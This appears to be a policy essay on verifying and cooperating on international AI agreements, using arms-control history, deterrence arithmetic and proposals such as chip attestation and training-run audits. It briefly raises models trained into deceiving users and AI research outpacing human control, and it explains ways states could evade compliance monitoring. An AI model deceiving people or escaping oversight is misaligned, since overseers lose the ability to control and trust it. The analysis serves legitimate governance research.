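The treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, since nobody can predict the yield of a new bomb exactly. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. A limit on AI training might need a similar allowance, for instance when a developer has to repeat part of a run after a fault.

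### How much detection is enough

Monitoring does not have to catch every cheat, as long as it makes cheating a bad bet.

Illustration 3: deterrence

Suppose a state gains g = 10 by cheating and loses L = 40 if the other side catches it, perhaps through sanctions. Let p be the probability of detection. If the state keeps its gain even when caught, cheating is worth g − pL on average. This is negative when

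p > g/L = 10/40 = 25 per cent.

At a detection probability of 20 per cent, cheating has an expected value of 2, so the state has an incentive to cheat. At 30 per cent, the expected value is −2. If the state also forfeits its gain when caught, for instance because it has to delete the forbidden model, the detection probability needed to deter cheating falls to g/(g + L), or 20 per cent.

Deterrence depends as much on the penalty, L, as on the monitoring. With L = 12, the probability of detection would have to exceed 83 per cent, and with L below 10 even certain detection would not deter a state that keeps its gain. The Seoul commitments have this weakness, since a company that visibly breaks them risks little more than embarrassment.

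A government that expects an AI lead to be decisive has a larger g. If g rises to 30 while L stays at 40, the threshold rises from 25 to 75 per cent. Monitoring that would be good enough for an ordinary arms agreement might then be inadequate for an AI agreement. The calculation also assumes that the other side is willing to impose the penalty and finds the violation early enough for the penalty to hurt.

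### False alarms

Checks can also accuse a party that has done nothing wrong.

Illustration 4: how often an alarm is right

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 parties, of which 10 per cent cheat. The inspectors catch 80 per cent of the cheats and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Complying | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

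Only 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64 per cent, are correct. A single alarm is weaker evidence of cheating when fewer parties cheat. If 1 per cent of the parties cheated instead of 10, the same checks would produce about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only 14 per cent of alarms would be correct.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish states that comply. With the payoffs in Illustration 3 and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a complying state loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average through wrongful punishment. The chance of detecting cheating then has to exceed 30 per cent, instead of 25, to make cheating the worse choice.

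A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If the inspectors punished only parties that failed both checks, they would catch 64 of the 100 cheats and wrongly punish about two of the 900 honest parties, so about 97 per cent of accusations would be right. They would miss more cheats than before, but a detection rate of 64 per cent is still far above the threshold in the example. Repeating the same check does not help if the same fault causes an error each time.

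### When checking reveals too much

States could check each other's compliance by allowing inspections, but they seldom do, even though arming is expensive and both sides could save money by agreeing on limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that a state that allows inspections may reveal more than its compliance.

In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. In a "closed deal" the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open deal" the arming state helps, for example by admitting inspectors. Either deal must meet a transparency requirement, which makes secret arming not worth the risk. If one leaves out the discounting of future benefits, the requirement is

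(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from its new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what the cheat expects to gain.

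An open deal also has to meet a security requirement. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if meeting the transparency requirement takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The tempted state could become transparent enough that the other would almost certainly detect any cheating. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why arms control fails.

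The conflict between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets has arisen in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They did not limit aircraft, since factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but the British Admiralty feared that inspections would show how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

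A state's refusal to admit inspectors can falsely suggest that it is hiding a banned programme. Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, after the Gulf War, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected him personally, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

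For verification, AI probably resembles aircraft more than battleships. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but its chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may see valuable secrets. For much the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact. Vaynman and Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

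One reply is to design checks that disclose as little as possible. The Open Skies Treaty fixes the resolution of the sensors that surveillance aircraft may carry. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before take-off to check that it is unarmed and carries only the agreed sensors. The observed country may also supply the aircraft. It therefore knows how much detail the flight can record.

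American and Soviet negotiators found a similar solution for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the check good enough.

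Such designs show that negotiators can make the conflict milder, which is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's treatment of the missile treaty as a case where it had become mild. An AI counterpart might be a meter that reports only whether a data centre has exceeded a computing limit. The host would have to trust that the meter transmitted nothing else, and the other side would have to trust that the host had not altered it. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor who reports only whether a state is complying, but both rivals would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it.

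### Proposed methods for AI

The simplest method is for states to declare their data centres and how they use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the distinction between correct and complete declarations from nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks for both. The paper also reviews ways of estimating the computing power used to train a model, either from the settings of the training run or from how the hardware was used.

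Inspectors can sometimes verify that a site is within the 10^27-operation limit just by counting its chips. Suppose each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second. A site with 20,000 chips could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year at full speed, so it could not break the limit alone, and inspectors would not need to look at its software. A site with 100,000 chips running at 40 per cent of capacity could reach the limit in about 290 days, so inspectors would have to learn what those chips were doing.

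Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors have to look for undeclared sites. Under the model pledge above, ten linked sites with 4,900 chips each would not have to be declared, yet together they could exceed the limit within a year. If the inspecting side could obtain chip sales and electricity records, it might find such sites.

Inspectors can visit a site, count its chips and compare its records with the declaration. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections and other access can often take their place. This is encouraging for allies, but rivals would still face Coe and Vaynman's problem, because they are reluctant to give that access. A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member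 to demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2021 source according to which no member had ever done so.

In hardware-based attestation, a chip signs a short record of, for example, the software it loaded or the number of operations it performed, using a secret digital key that the manufacturer stored in it. The other side can check the signature with a matching public key without seeing the model or the data. But the state being checked has the chip and may have years to extract the key or feed the chip false information. That state may also suspect that the manufacturer's government has hidden something in the chip, which would be a serious obstacle to verification between China and the United States if the chips were American.

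A verifiable audit lets an outsider test a developer's account of a training run. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and deposits a digital fingerprint of each copy and of the data. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. An auditor later picks random segments of the run, repeats them on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that each produces the next saved copy.

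Repeating a random sample of segments keeps the work manageable. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the segments, an auditor who repeats 20 segments has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^20). Repeating six would give a chance of about 26 per cent, just over the threshold in Illustration 3. Auditors would have to allow for tiny numerical differences between runs, and a developer might exploit that allowance. The audit also covers only the run that the developer has declared.

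States could begin declarations and chip counts with existing techniques if they agreed to them, but attestation and audits that would convince a hostile government still need development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) still urged the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that parties that distrust each other could make agreements.

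### The Joint Verification Experiment

States can collaborate on a measuring method and then use it to check commitments that each carries out alone. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, when they measured two nuclear explosions together.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was coordination, since the United States and the Soviet Union each limited their own tests. Both said they were observing it, but it remained unratified for 16 years. The official American reason was doubt that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the waves it sends through the ground. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb looks larger when exploded in Kazakhstan. The error can be large. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska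 in 1965, the formula it used for Nevada put the yield at 300 kilotons.

In 1977 an American scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction for this, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so as not to underestimate any Soviet test. This reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false alarms more likely. According to van der Vink and Paine, this is why the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. With the best correction, the few Soviet tests that still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons were within the scatter expected from legal tests.

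President Reagan's administration wanted to measure the yields of Soviet nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave, and scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

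Moscow preferred seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to allow both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons and to write whichever proved accurate into the treaties (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*). The White House said in a statement that the United States hoped the experiment would lead the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

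The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. CORRTEX, the method the Americans favoured, measured it at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was apparently over the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed this out and reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they were probably right. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could give a reading anywhere between 108 and 182. But the Soviet Union could have used the same defence against many of the American accusations.

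The second explosion took place on 14 September at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with American scientists present. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined two seismic estimates and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They took the match as support for earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty.

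Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic methods could have been about as accurate as CORRTEX all along if the countries had calibrated them with explosions of known yield. They also show the benefit of combining independent measurements. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K/√Z).

Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

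The two governments then agreed on new verification rules. The US Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine give it less credit, arguing that the real obstacle was political because the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want further limits on testing. CORRTEX suited them because it cannot detect a secret test unless someone first drills a hole beside the hidden bomb. Negotiating over it also took time away from work on a complete ban.

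These accounts are compatible. The experiment removed a technical objection to one modest treaty, but it could not make either government want a stronger one. It also gave weapons scientists from the two countries their first chance to work together. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, considered this collaboration the main result.

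An AI version could begin with a harmless model. Engineers from two rival countries would train it on a cluster of known size, and each side would estimate the computing power used with its own instruments. In a second round, one team would try to hide a larger run and the other would try to find it. After enough trials, they could measure the detection and false-alarm rates, which are only assumed in Illustrations 3 and 4. Each government could then use the agreed method to check the other's parallel commitments without either side revealing its best models.

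AI would be harder to verify in some ways. The countries would have to repeat the trials because developers keep changing their chips and training methods, whereas the physics of an explosion does not change. The 1988 teams also knew where and when the explosions would happen. Successful trials at a declared data centre would do little to help find hidden ones, just as CORRTEX did little to help detect secret tests.

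### "Pacing the Frontier" and current research

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools of this kind. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together.

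More than 1,100 people had signed by 28 July, and the number later reached 1,386. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI responded that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and Anthropic pointed to the need for tools to do so.

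The signatories asked for the means to make a pause possible, but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask for a pause. Under the 2025 definitions, countries would first collaborate on tools and could later coordinate by each restraining its own companies. The United States and the Soviet Union followed the same order when they tested their instruments before ratifying the limit.

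Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The signatories do not define the "pace" of AI development or name a tool, a budget or a deadline, so almost any American support for research could count as a response. The request therefore cannot be checked, though its vagueness is understandable in a text meant to attract people from competing companies. One signatory, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

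The US government can already hold back individual American models. Fortune reports that two of Anthropic's models were suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. But a foreign government cannot confirm what American companies do with unreleased models, and American officials know little more about unreleased Chinese models.

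Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote their recommendations in reply to the letter. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they favour preparing for it. Under their plan, the government would define the point at which automated AI research becomes too risky. Beyond that point, companies would have incentives to shift resources from the most dangerous research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

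Such a shift would be much harder for another country to verify than a cap on training runs. An inspector can count chips, but would have to examine a company's internal work to learn whether its AI agents were doing dangerous or harmless research. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information on automated research never leaves the companies. One bill they describe, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The American government would at least learn from these reports what its own companies were doing, which it has to know before it can make a credible declaration to other countries.

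Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals, although a partner might tamper with tools that the two sides build together. Most of the proposals above come from independent researchers, and governments' published joint work has had a different purpose. The three exercises by the network of AI safety institutes measured what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, not whether a state was keeping an agreement. As in the 1988 experiment, the teams in the network's pilot measured the same thing, got different answers and traced the cause. But the network's members are mostly allies, and they were testing a model that anyone could download.

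Company leaders have since become more outspoken. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September 2026 other major developers backed an essay in which Amodei urged the industry to slow down, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. A company that publicly supports a slowdown may still suspect that its competitors are privately carrying on, and it is no better able than a government to find out.

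## What each form exposes the parties to

A state can lose by cooperating with a rival even if the rival keeps every promise. Its engineers may teach the rival's engineers a technique that improves weapons as well as safety, or the two states may adopt a standard that suits the rival's companies better than its own. The risk depends on both the subject of the work and how closely the parties work together, which are easy to confuse.

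### The four risks

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that rivals run when they cooperate on technical AI safety. They do not claim the list is complete.

Shared safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, because many safety techniques also improve performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also more useful to customers. A safety advance can also make a system reliable enough for uses that were previously too risky. A state that wants to keep such improvements to itself loses by sharing the research. Some projects may be too dangerous for a state to pursue even alone.

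The work may also help a rival more than it helps the state itself, which mostly worries whichever state is ahead. The rival can apply the results, or its staff can use the knowledge and equipment they gain access to beyond the project. American companies once set up joint ventures in China to reach customers and hire talent, and these also gave the Chinese technology industry a considerable boost. Both sides can benefit, however. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's lab in Beijing, introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced machine learning.

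Some work reveals secrets unrelated to how AI is built. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak. A rival state that took part in the study would learn this too.

Finally, a partner may use the work to do deliberate harm, such as by tampering with a system that both sides rely on or using shared computers for a harmful project. The other three risks can arise even when both partners act in good faith, so a state cannot avoid them just by choosing a partner it trusts.

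### How the risks vary by subject

Bucknall and colleagues rated four subjects of research against these risks.

| Subject | Advances AI generally | Advances a rival's AI | Reveals sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
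| Shared infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

The ratings are expert judgements. Nobody counted leaks or acts of sabotage in past projects, and there is no formula for what makes a risk "moderate". Several of the low ratings also assume that the partners will avoid the dangerous parts of a subject. For example, verification research is rated "minimal" for its effect on AI in general because partners can leave out methods that might uncover new abilities in a model, and the rating applies only if they do.

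Infrastructure carries the most risk because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and engineers who connect it to existing national systems may have to reveal how those systems work. But partners who share a cluster are more likely to notice what the others do with it. Evaluations carry a high risk of exposing sensitive information because testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyber attacks may require a lot of specialist knowledge about both.

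Bucknall and colleagues rated subjects rather than forms of cooperation, so the table can't show that coordination is generally safer than collaboration. The two subjects they consider safest suit different forms. They recommend that governments coordinate on protocols, but expect verification tools to benefit from joint development, since each side will more readily trust a tool its own engineers helped build. Comparing the two forms requires keeping the subject the same.

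### Three ways to work on the same evaluation

Suppose two rival governments both want to know whether AI models can carry out cyber attacks.

Governments could agree on a common protocol and test their own countries' models at home. The protocol might fix the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and what counts as success. The governments would share only the protocol, and perhaps a summary of the results, so this is coordination. But a rival could still learn something from the protocol if it explains how to bring out a model's full ability. For example, testers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built this instruction into some of their products.

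The two governments could instead write a benchmark together. Their specialists would exchange draft questions, model answers and scoring software, and each government could still run the finished test alone. This is collaboration because the governments share the task of writing the benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues see limited opportunities for deliberate harm in this work. The bigger worry is that a realistic question about attacking a power station contains some of what an attacker needs to know. A benchmark for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. This effect is welcome for a safety benchmark, because developers who compete for a high score will make their models safer.

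In the closest form of collaboration, staff from both countries would test a model together, using the same systems. The visiting team might need privileged access to a private model, the testing software and the records of what the model did. It would also see how the other side's experts work. Bucknall and colleagues think the opportunities for harm are greater here, but that such harm is unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

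| Way of working | Form | What crosses between the parties | What a party mainly exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests under a common protocol | Coordination | Rules, settings and perhaps results | Testing techniques described in the protocol |
| A jointly written benchmark | Collaboration | Questions, answers, scoring software and expert advice | Specialist knowledge of the subject |
| Joint testing with model access | Collaboration | The above, plus access to models, test systems and records | The model, the systems and its experts' working methods |

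For the same subject and models, exposure appears to increase from the top of the table to the bottom. This ranking is an inference from separate remarks by Bucknall and colleagues about protocols, benchmarks and model access. They do not present it themselves.

The order can change with the subject or the model. Joint testing of an open-weight model gives a partner no access it didn't already have. Sharing a detailed protocol for drawing out a model's advice on biological weapons could reveal far more than jointly testing whether a model produces biased text. A government that wants to limit its exposure should therefore consider the subject before choosing the form of cooperation.

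Separate testing also has a drawback, because two rivals who exchanged only their final scores might never learn why the scores differed. The teams in the November 2024 pilot exercise, by contrast, could compare code and output logs.

### When parallel work goes wrong

A state that coordinates usually reveals less than one that collaborates, but it relies more on what the others claim to be doing. If a partner cheats undetected, a pledge can leave the state worse off than no pledge would. In the restraint game, a state that restrains itself because it believes a false promise gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got without the promise.

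Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, but only with substantial political will and some participation by the countries being monitored. They expect better algorithms and methods for spreading training over many sites to make verification harder. A pledge between governments that refuse to take part in verification offers reassurance but no way to check compliance, and it may weaken domestic support for defences against a breach.

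A government can falsely reassure its partners without lying. Test scores depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, as the pilot's reading test showed, so a government that makes little effort may honestly report that a model is harmless. Its partners would be wrong to relax, but they might have no grounds to accuse it of breaking the agreement.

States can also cheat by leaving the work to others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask what follows if AI safety is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it and one user doesn't leave less for the rest. If it is, each state benefits from what others spend on safety, even if it spends nothing itself.

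Illustration 5: leaving the work to others

Suppose ten states each decide whether to spend 1 on safety research, and every 1 spent gives each of the ten a benefit of 0.3. If all ten spend, each receives 3 in benefits, a net gain of 2. If one state quietly spends nothing, it gains 2.7 and the others gain only 1.7 each. Each state does better by not spending, whatever the others do, but if none of them spends, none gains anything.

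The problem disappears for a state that would itself get back more than it spent, because it would pay for the research regardless. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers may be in this position. Other countries would then get some safety for free, but the great powers might supply it by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead.

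A standard can favour one party even if everybody follows it. Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that the main difficulty in international communications was that states disagreed about which of several good deals to choose, not that they missed deals that would have benefited them all. The deals they disagreed about were all on the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better without making another worse off. In the standards game, the outcomes where both states use A or both use B are on this frontier.

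Krasner explained the results by states' interests and relative power. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the Earth, power was uneven and states disagreed on basic principles, so they created no regime. They created regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution of benefits alone, but the rules changed with the balance of power.

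A state can gain an advantage in the standards game by moving first. If State 1 builds all its tools around A and makes clear that it won't change them, State 2's best reply is to use A as well, although it would rather both used B. A country with many AI developers could do much the same by giving away good testing software before anyone else has any. The choice of what to measure can also favour one side. A limit on computing power, for instance, would burden a country whose developers rely on very large training runs more than one whose developers can manage with fewer chips.

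Bucknall and colleagues rate the opportunities for harm from protocols as "minimal" because people who write a protocol do not handle any AI systems. They add that parties have sometimes used standards to advance their own interests, as Chinese actors did with some International Telecommunication Union standards. The low rating is reasonable for sabotage, but a standard could still seriously harm a state's interests by disadvantaging its companies for years.

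### When help requires close contact

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) studied how states have shared nuclear safety and security technology, including with Cold War rivals. He argues that the complexity of the technology affects how much contact the transfer requires. States can explain a simple idea in a document or a meeting. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, so specialists from both sides have to work together for some time.

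In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, explain that both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation. The early devices were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away sensitive information about their weapons. Helping to fit a more elaborate lock into the other side's warheads would have required the engineers to discuss how the warheads worked.

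Even simple help is easier between people who already know each other. According to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, earlier contact between specialists was important to the success of cooperation with the Soviet Union. The lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, although circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing.

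The same difference probably exists in AI. If one government learned that a particular training method made models deceive their users, it could warn a rival in a page of text. If it had developed a delicate technique for detecting deception inside a model, its engineers might have to spend weeks adapting the technique to the rival's systems. They would see much of those systems, and the rival's engineers would learn skills they could use elsewhere. Help that requires closer contact therefore exposes both sides more.

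States can't always arrange such contact when they need it. About ten years ago, China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. These meetings maintain some of the relationships that a future transfer might depend on, but they can't replace engineers working on the same device.

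### The dispute over joint work with rivals

The national-security case against technical cooperation with China starts from the overlap between safety and capability. RAND gives several examples. Developers can use RLHF to train a model to respect freedom and equality or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyber attacks could also be used to train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are under American export controls.

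RAND also warns that a rival may respond to better safety by taking more risks. The commentary compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that if they helped Pakistan control its nuclear weapons better, Pakistan would keep the weapons at a higher state of readiness, and the overall risk would rise.

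Illustration 6: safer systems, more accidents

Suppose a rival's armed forces use 20 AI systems, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. The expected number of accidents is 0.4 a year. A safety technique shared by another state cuts the chance to 1 per cent, and the armed forces become confident enough to use 60 systems. The expected number of accidents rises to 0.6 a year. Sharing the technique would have reduced the expected number only if the armed forces had used fewer than 40 systems.

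RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, though it accepts that there is some truth in the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND's argument has become stronger since the commentary appeared in January 2025, because hundreds of people at leading AI companies now warn that AI research may soon be automated. CAISI estimated the American lead at roughly eight months, so a shared technique that saved Chinese developers two months would remove a quarter of it.

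However, this argument applies only to techniques the rival does not already have. Chinese developers don't need American help to use RLHF, because many published papers describe it. The comparison with seatbelts also depends on how the rival behaves. If a government would deploy its systems regardless of their safety, making them safer would only reduce accidents.

RAND favours engaging with China on less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model's abilities deserve more concern, rather than avoiding it altogether. The United States could also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. RAND does not regard the lack of an official Chinese counterpart to the American institute as an obstacle, since several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work.

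The American government has since gone somewhat further, with the exchange of testing practices that Scott Bessent said he expected in November 2026. In the same speech, The Straits Times reported, he said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, but that their dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Whether RAND's objections apply to the exchange depends on what officials share. They could describe when they test a model and who reviews the results without revealing much, but explaining exactly how to draw out a model's hacking skills would give away the kind of technique RAND wants to protect. Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

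Supporters of cooperation accept that safety and capability overlap. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, observe that some safety measures may advance capabilities and that others may need advanced capabilities to work. Bucknall and colleagues list the same danger first among their four risks. Supporters and critics disagree mostly about whether partners can separate the useful work from the dangerous work, and whether a rival's accidents are a greater threat than its progress.

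There is a strong case against joint tests of dangerous abilities that require access to private models. An error in such a test could give a rival both military knowledge and a better model, and a government can often learn what it needs by running its own tests. The case against joint work is much weaker for shared definitions, research that is already public, and tools that check a claim without changing a model. RAND's commentary hardly discusses such tools, and its three technical examples all concern methods that help developers build or improve models.

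### Safeguards

Academics and companies already follow some rules for working with foreign partners. Under national guidelines, academics are typically asked to check sanctions lists and to consider whether others could misuse their research and whether their partners have military links. In the United States, companies must report certain foreign investments to a government committee, which reviews them for national security risks. Governments are much less open about the procedures they use for their own joint projects. Bucknall and colleagues find that few existing rules address particular technologies. A university can learn from a sanctions list whom to avoid, but not whether a certain testing method would improve a partner's models.

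Partners can guard against tampering by developing a tool in the open and paying outsiders who find faults. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this approach for a mechanism that manufacturers could add to AI chips. The mechanism would check whether a chip's user is complying with an agreement while keeping sensitive details private. Its design would be fully open source so that rivals could audit it themselves.

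Open development works less well against the other risks, because the rival gets everything the partners produce. It suits tools that neither side minds the other having, such as software for checking records, but not tests built on secret knowledge of weapons. Even with an open hardware design, each side must still confirm that the chips in use match it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes up to six overlapping layers of verification, which would help because a fault in one layer need not defeat the others.

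A simpler safeguard is to restrict the topic. Two rivals could study whether models invent facts or produce biased text, and agree not to discuss cyber attacks or biological weapons. They would reveal very little, but they might also learn nothing about the dangers that worry them most. The boundary may also be hard to keep. A method for making a model more truthful could make it more useful to a military planner, even if the researchers never discussed military uses.

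Partners can limit what a protocol reveals by specifying outcomes instead of methods. For example, they can require a model to refuse nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack without revealing how to train it to refuse. But a partner that doesn't know how to meet the requirement gets no help from it.

Secure testing environments would let partners work on more sensitive subjects. One party would put its model into a protected computing system, the other would add its secret test questions, and only an agreed result would come out. Neither would see the other's input. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private, but these fall far short of a system that two hostile governments would trust with their best models and secrets.

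Even a secure environment that worked perfectly would make mistakes harder to find, because it would hide the code and logs testers use to trace them. The partners could reduce this problem by practising first on an open-weight model, with everything visible, and moving to the secure environment only once their methods agreed. They would also need to limit the number of tests, since a party that can submit thousands of questions and see each score may gradually work out what the environment is meant to hide.

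### Conditions that favour each form

Coordination suits a goal that each party can pursue with its own means, such as regulating its own companies or keeping humans in control of its own weapons. It works best if nobody gains by cheating, or if the others can detect cheating in time. It is also the better choice if collaboration would require sharing knowledge that would strengthen a rival. The parties should have roughly equal influence over any common standard, or at least a way to revise it, because a state that finds the rules unfair has less reason to keep following them.

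Collaboration makes more sense if neither party can do the work alone, or if both have to trust the result. For example, experts in several languages can write a better multilingual test than any one country's experts, and a state is likely to distrust a measuring tool built by its rival. Unless the partners are close allies, they should choose a subject on which they have few secrets to lose. If the work requires tacit knowledge, they also need specialists who can meet regularly over several years, which rivals may not be able to promise.

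Some goals meet neither set of conditions. Two rival states may both want to stop a race to build a dangerous kind of AI, yet each may be tempted to cheat and unwilling to let the other check its compliance. Until they accept some form of verification, each would be wise not to rely on the other's promises.
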